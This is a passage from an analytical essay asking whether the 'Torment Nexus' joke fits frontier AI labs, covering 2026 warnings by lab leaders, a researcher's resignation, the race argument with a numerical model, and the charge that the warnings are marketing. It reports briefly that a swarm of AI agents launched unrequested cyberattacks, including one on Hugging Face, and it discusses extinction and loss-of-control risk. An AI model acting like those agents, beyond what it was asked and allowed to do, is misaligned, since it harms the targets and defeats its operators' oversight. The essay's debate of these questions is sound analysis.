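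Jim Ray's July 2023 parody had already featured an employee who knew about the demon but stayed for the sake of their career. Eve offers a loftier motive, which he calls "epistemological expansionism". People who think this way believe it is always wrong not to seek more knowledge, so they regard inventions such as the nuclear bomb as inevitable.

The atomic bomb is an excellent example of the amended reading but a poor one of Eve's motive. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. The next year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. He later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and explained that he had known what it would mean because he had read Wells. In 1939 he helped start the American bomb project anyway, because he feared that Germany would build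 a bomb first. Szilard understood the cautionary tale, and his attempt to keep the patent secret shows that he did not think knowledge must always advance.

Eve also attributes the knowledge of danger to a philosophy and the building to corporations, and these could involve different people. It is common for some people in an industry to worry about what others are building. Eve's charge holds only against particular people or companies that know of the danger and build anyway, and he doesn't name any.

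People in the industry can also make the charge against themselves. Software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke used "We're Building the Torment Nexus" as a chapter title in *We Just Build Hammers*, her 2025 book on responsible technology. The company in Blechman's tweet announces almost the same thing proudly, but in a book about responsible technology it reads as a confession. In *What Tech Calls Governing* (2026), Adrian Daub of Stanford University connects the phrase with far-right politics in Silicon Valley and the second Trump administration. He thinks powerful people in both identify with dystopia and experience their own power as if somebody else were wielding it. Someone who built technology with that attitude would know about the danger without feeling responsible for it.

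### How often the joke names a lab

Know Your Meme's figures for the tweet stop in mid-2022, before any of these uses, so they don't show how many people now apply it to AI. By 2025 it had become a cliché, at least among critics of the industry. That September, Gabriel Burrow, who edits the *MOSF Journal of Science Fiction*, called it "a common joke within science fiction circles".

On the day of Ahmari's lecture, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recorded *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, with the reporter Reo Eveleth. They discussed science fiction and AI, starting from Stross's Scientific American article. At the end, Eveleth proposed a medal for getting through the whole conversation without saying "Torment Nexus", and Bender then signed off by telling listeners to avoid it.

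Their earlier discussion was more sceptical than the sign-off suggests. Eveleth doubted that technologists are really trying to make their favourite books come true, and doubted even more that better books would improve them. Eveleth thought stories in which bullied, brilliant boys end up in charge were a likelier influence. Bender found Stross's case convincing where it dealt with the belief that the future in the stories is inevitable and the only question is how fast to run towards it.

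Their main target in the episode was the Future of Life Institute, which isn't a lab either. The nonprofit campaigns about the dangers of AI, and it sponsors hopeful stories about AI partly because people kept bringing up *The Terminator* in response to its warnings. Eveleth objected that *The Terminator* already does what the institute asks of fiction, by imagining what happens when a powerful technology runs unchecked. Altman came up near the end, when the hosts mocked his suggestion that a model might prove its general intelligence by solving quantum gravity.

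Most critics who have used the phrase about AI have aimed it just as broadly. Eve blames "Silicon Valley's corporations", and Jill Lepore, who cites the tweet in her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, blames technologists who mistake cautionary tales for guidebooks. Boucher and McAvan are the exception. They name the heads of four labs, though they borrow the joke from Stross, who was writing about billionaires in general.

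People also apply the phrase to technologies other than AI. In January 2024 Gizmodo used it for a metaverse platform from Ernest Cline, whose novel *Ready Player One* arguably warned against getting lost in one. Burrow's essay was called "Metaverse or Torment Nexus?" In July 2026 Will Mason-Wilkes of the University of Birmingham applied the term to British plans for new kinds of aircraft.

One reason critics seldom name a lab may be that the joke needs a specific fictional work that the product resembles. It is easy to say what Netflix copied, but a general-purpose chatbot is only slightly like any of the many computers in fiction. OpenAI's talking assistant did have an obvious original in a film, so Roose could tell the company to finish watching it.

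## Whether the joke fits companies that warn about AI themselves

When Roose told companies to finish watching *Her*, he assumed they had not thought about the ending. Read literally, the company in Blechman's tweet makes the same kind of mistake. It is hard to say the same of the frontier labs in 2026, since their own executives and researchers made some of the year's grimmest predictions about AI.

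### The warnings of 2026

In January, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought AI that capable might be only a year or two away, and warned that it might turn on humanity, help terrorists kill millions, help a dictator seize power or put huge numbers of people out of work. He also wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", a passage highlighted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But he called humanity's odds good and rejected the view that powerful AI will inevitably turn against people.

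On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

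Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

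Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

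Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). That same week, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require labs to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators to their offices, and limit how fast they let AI improve itself.

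People who talk like this have not missed the warning, so the literal reading fails for them. It may fit some people at OpenAI, if Coxon's description is right. He wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. An engineer who has heard that AI could end humanity, and goes on working as though it could not, does resemble the company in Blechman's tweet. But this is one man's impression, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Nor does it apply to everyone at OpenAI. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling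 with our lives”*).

The joke also assumes that the warning came from a novel, and these warnings did not. Amodei clearly enjoys science fiction. He opens the January essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, and his headings include "I'm sorry, Dave", a line spoken by the computer in *2001*, and "Black seas of infinity", from an H. P. Lovecraft story whose narrator thinks people were never meant to voyage far. But these references are decoration, and in the same essay he complains about alarmists whose language was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In September he gave two reasons for slowing down, both from his own industry. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face.

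The attack on Hugging Face happened, so no lab can dismiss it as fiction. The link between that attack and human extinction is still open to argument, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that nobody can check. Other researchers have given similar estimates, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

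Fiction plays one part in the danger Amodei describes. AI models learn from text that includes many stories about AIs that rebel, and he worries that a model could pick up expectations about its own behaviour from them. A cautionary tale could then help cause the disaster it warns about, even if every builder had understood the warning.

### The race argument

That leaves the amended reading, in which the builder accepts the warning and builds anyway. Anthropic says almost exactly this about itself. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves". Anthropic denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs that care about safety should be at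 the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less.

This is the race argument, and it needs three premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. A careful lab at the front lowers the risk.
3. By taking part, the lab does not worsen the race by more than it helps.

Anthropic's short statement leaves out the last of these, but without it the bet could easily be a bad one.

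In January Amodei argued that powerful AI is coming anyway. He said the recipe is simple, so if one company refuses to follow it, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. The state of the market supports his point about other companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, puts open-source and Chinese developers only a few months behind the leading labs.

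Dave Karpf, who often dissects essays by technology executives, rejects the premise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable for companies to build. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes tentative rules for when American companies may develop AI above a given level of capability.

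Amodei has moved some way towards his critics here. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and hoped for a slight moderation at most. By September he was writing that the industry must slow down. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, so he now treats AI's speed, but not its arrival, as a choice. But if labs and governments can slow AI together, "coming regardless" mainly describes what happens when one lab drops out alone, not what they could achieve by agreement. Coxon made this point when he asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

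The premise can also be sincerely believed and wrong. Szilard genuinely feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Today's labs have better evidence about their rivals because those rivals release their models to the public. Still, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead.

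### What a careful lab can do

According to Amodei, a careful lab can lower the risk even from models it doesn't build, by publishing safety techniques that others can copy and adopting good practices that put pressure on competitors. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own account.

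Anthropic can only spread safety techniques that exist. Hubinger says the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, it matters much less who builds the first one. Amodei replies that today's models are far better research subjects than those of 2023, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

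Competition can also make a lab less cautious. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to cut corners eventually. An AFP report published in The Star in June, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, offers some evidence of that pressure. In February, Anthropic had revised its internal guidelines to separate what it refuses to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone. This may be sensible if one company's restraint achieves nothing, but it also means that some of Anthropic's precautions depend on what its competitors do.

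Amodei's lab is also meant to improve the law, but in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim argued that his efforts there were badly out of proportion to his fears. Hashim assumed that Amodei meant what he wrote in the January essay, which said that powerful AI might be one or two years away and that laws should first require companies to be transparent, with stricter rules later if the evidence called for them. California took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass its transparency law, SB 53, so on Amodei's own timetable the stricter rules would probably arrive too late. Hashim also accused Anthropic of watering down bills and of taking money from the kind of undemocratic country whose AI ambitions Amodei warns about.

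The November outline answers part of this criticism, since compulsory testing and limits on self-improvement go far beyond transparency. But it is only an outline, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it has met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Karpf doubts one of its main parts, the outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has already begun to admit voluntarily. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to let them in, whereas an evaluator who works at Anthropic's invitation, for a fraction of what its employees earn, will probably end up applying for a job there.

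### Whether joining makes the race worse

Amodei admits that his strategy has "a real tension". A leading lab has the most influence over its competitors, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy. But by June both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new models every four to six weeks, and in September Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race.

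Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab leads and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful lab abstains, a careless one leads and the risk is 20%. If it takes part, it has an even chance of leading, so the risk averages 15%, and on these figures it should take part.

Now suppose that one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and this multiplies both risks by 1.5. They rise to 15% and 30%, and their midpoint is 22.5%. That is worse than the 20% from abstaining, so the case for joining fails. The two choices are equally good when the multiplier is 20/15, or 4/3, so the lab does good by joining only if the extra hurry raises the risks by less than a third.

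The margin can be much thinner than that. If Hubinger is right that there is no plan for superintelligence, a careful leader might reduce the risk only from 20% to 18%. Taking part would then bring it to 19%, and the gain would disappear if hurrying raised that figure by a little over 5%, back to 20%. The margin could also vanish. A lab valued in the hundreds of billions might close because it feared its own product, and this might frighten governments into slowing everyone else. If the risk then fell to 14%, taking part would be the worse choice even if it caused no extra hurry.

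Joining and staying are separate decisions, however, and with the same numbers a lab can be wrong to join but right to stay. Suppose the careful lab has already joined, the multiplier is 1.5, and its rivals would keep up their new pace if it left. Leaving would hand the lead to a careless lab at a risk of 30%, while staying would keep the risk at 22.5%. So people who think founding Anthropic was a mistake need a further argument to show that it should close. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the lab that has to estimate them stands to make a great deal of money if it concludes that it should carry on.

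### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June that they had filed for IPOs (first sales of shares to the public), and AFP's report in The Star described the suspicions this raised. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said the labs' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to deal with public hostility to AI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would sideline its competitors. Quartz had already described Amodei's January essay as a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying publicly.

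The amended reading assumes that the builder believes the warning, so it fails if the warnings are only marketing. A company that makes up a danger to raise its share price is dishonest, but it isn't knowingly building something that could kill everyone.

Coxon expected this charge and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives and senior researchers play down their fears to the press and admit them in private, the opposite of what a publicity campaign would do. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing by promoting the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Hubinger's reply is even harder to explain as advertising, since few investors want to hear from a senior employee that the company has no plan for the greatest danger its product poses.

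Sincerity and self-interest can go together. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he isn't worried enough to delay the share sale. His view fits the evidence better than the theory that everyone is pretending. It is also worse for Anthropic, because the amended reading describes a builder who believes the warning and puts the business first. A defender of the company could answer that staying at the frontier costs billions, which Anthropic has to raise somehow, but that answer depends on the race argument being right.

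### Whether warnings helped to create the labs

Schneier and Sanders write that developers who feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, each time saying that their own lab could be trusted. Market incentives, they argue, then turned each lab into the kind of corporation its founders had feared. Amodei's own account agrees with theirs about the founders' motives. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and says that his belief in reducing them by building AI carefully led to the founding of Anthropic.

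In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of human-level AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate its arrival. Altman said Yudkowsky had done this by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing, given those warnings, but he was also describing events he had taken part in.

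A warning about superintelligence contains two claims: that someone could build it and that it would be dangerous. The company in Blechman's tweet understands only the first. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have understood both and concluded that they should build it before someone worse did, so a clearer warning might only have made them hurry.

This doesn't show that the warnings did more harm than good. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and there was plenty of money in AI for people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. Some of those who took his fears seriously went into alignment research instead of starting companies. But the warnings complicate Brin's idea of a "self-preventing prophecy", because some of the people they frightened decided to build AI themselves.
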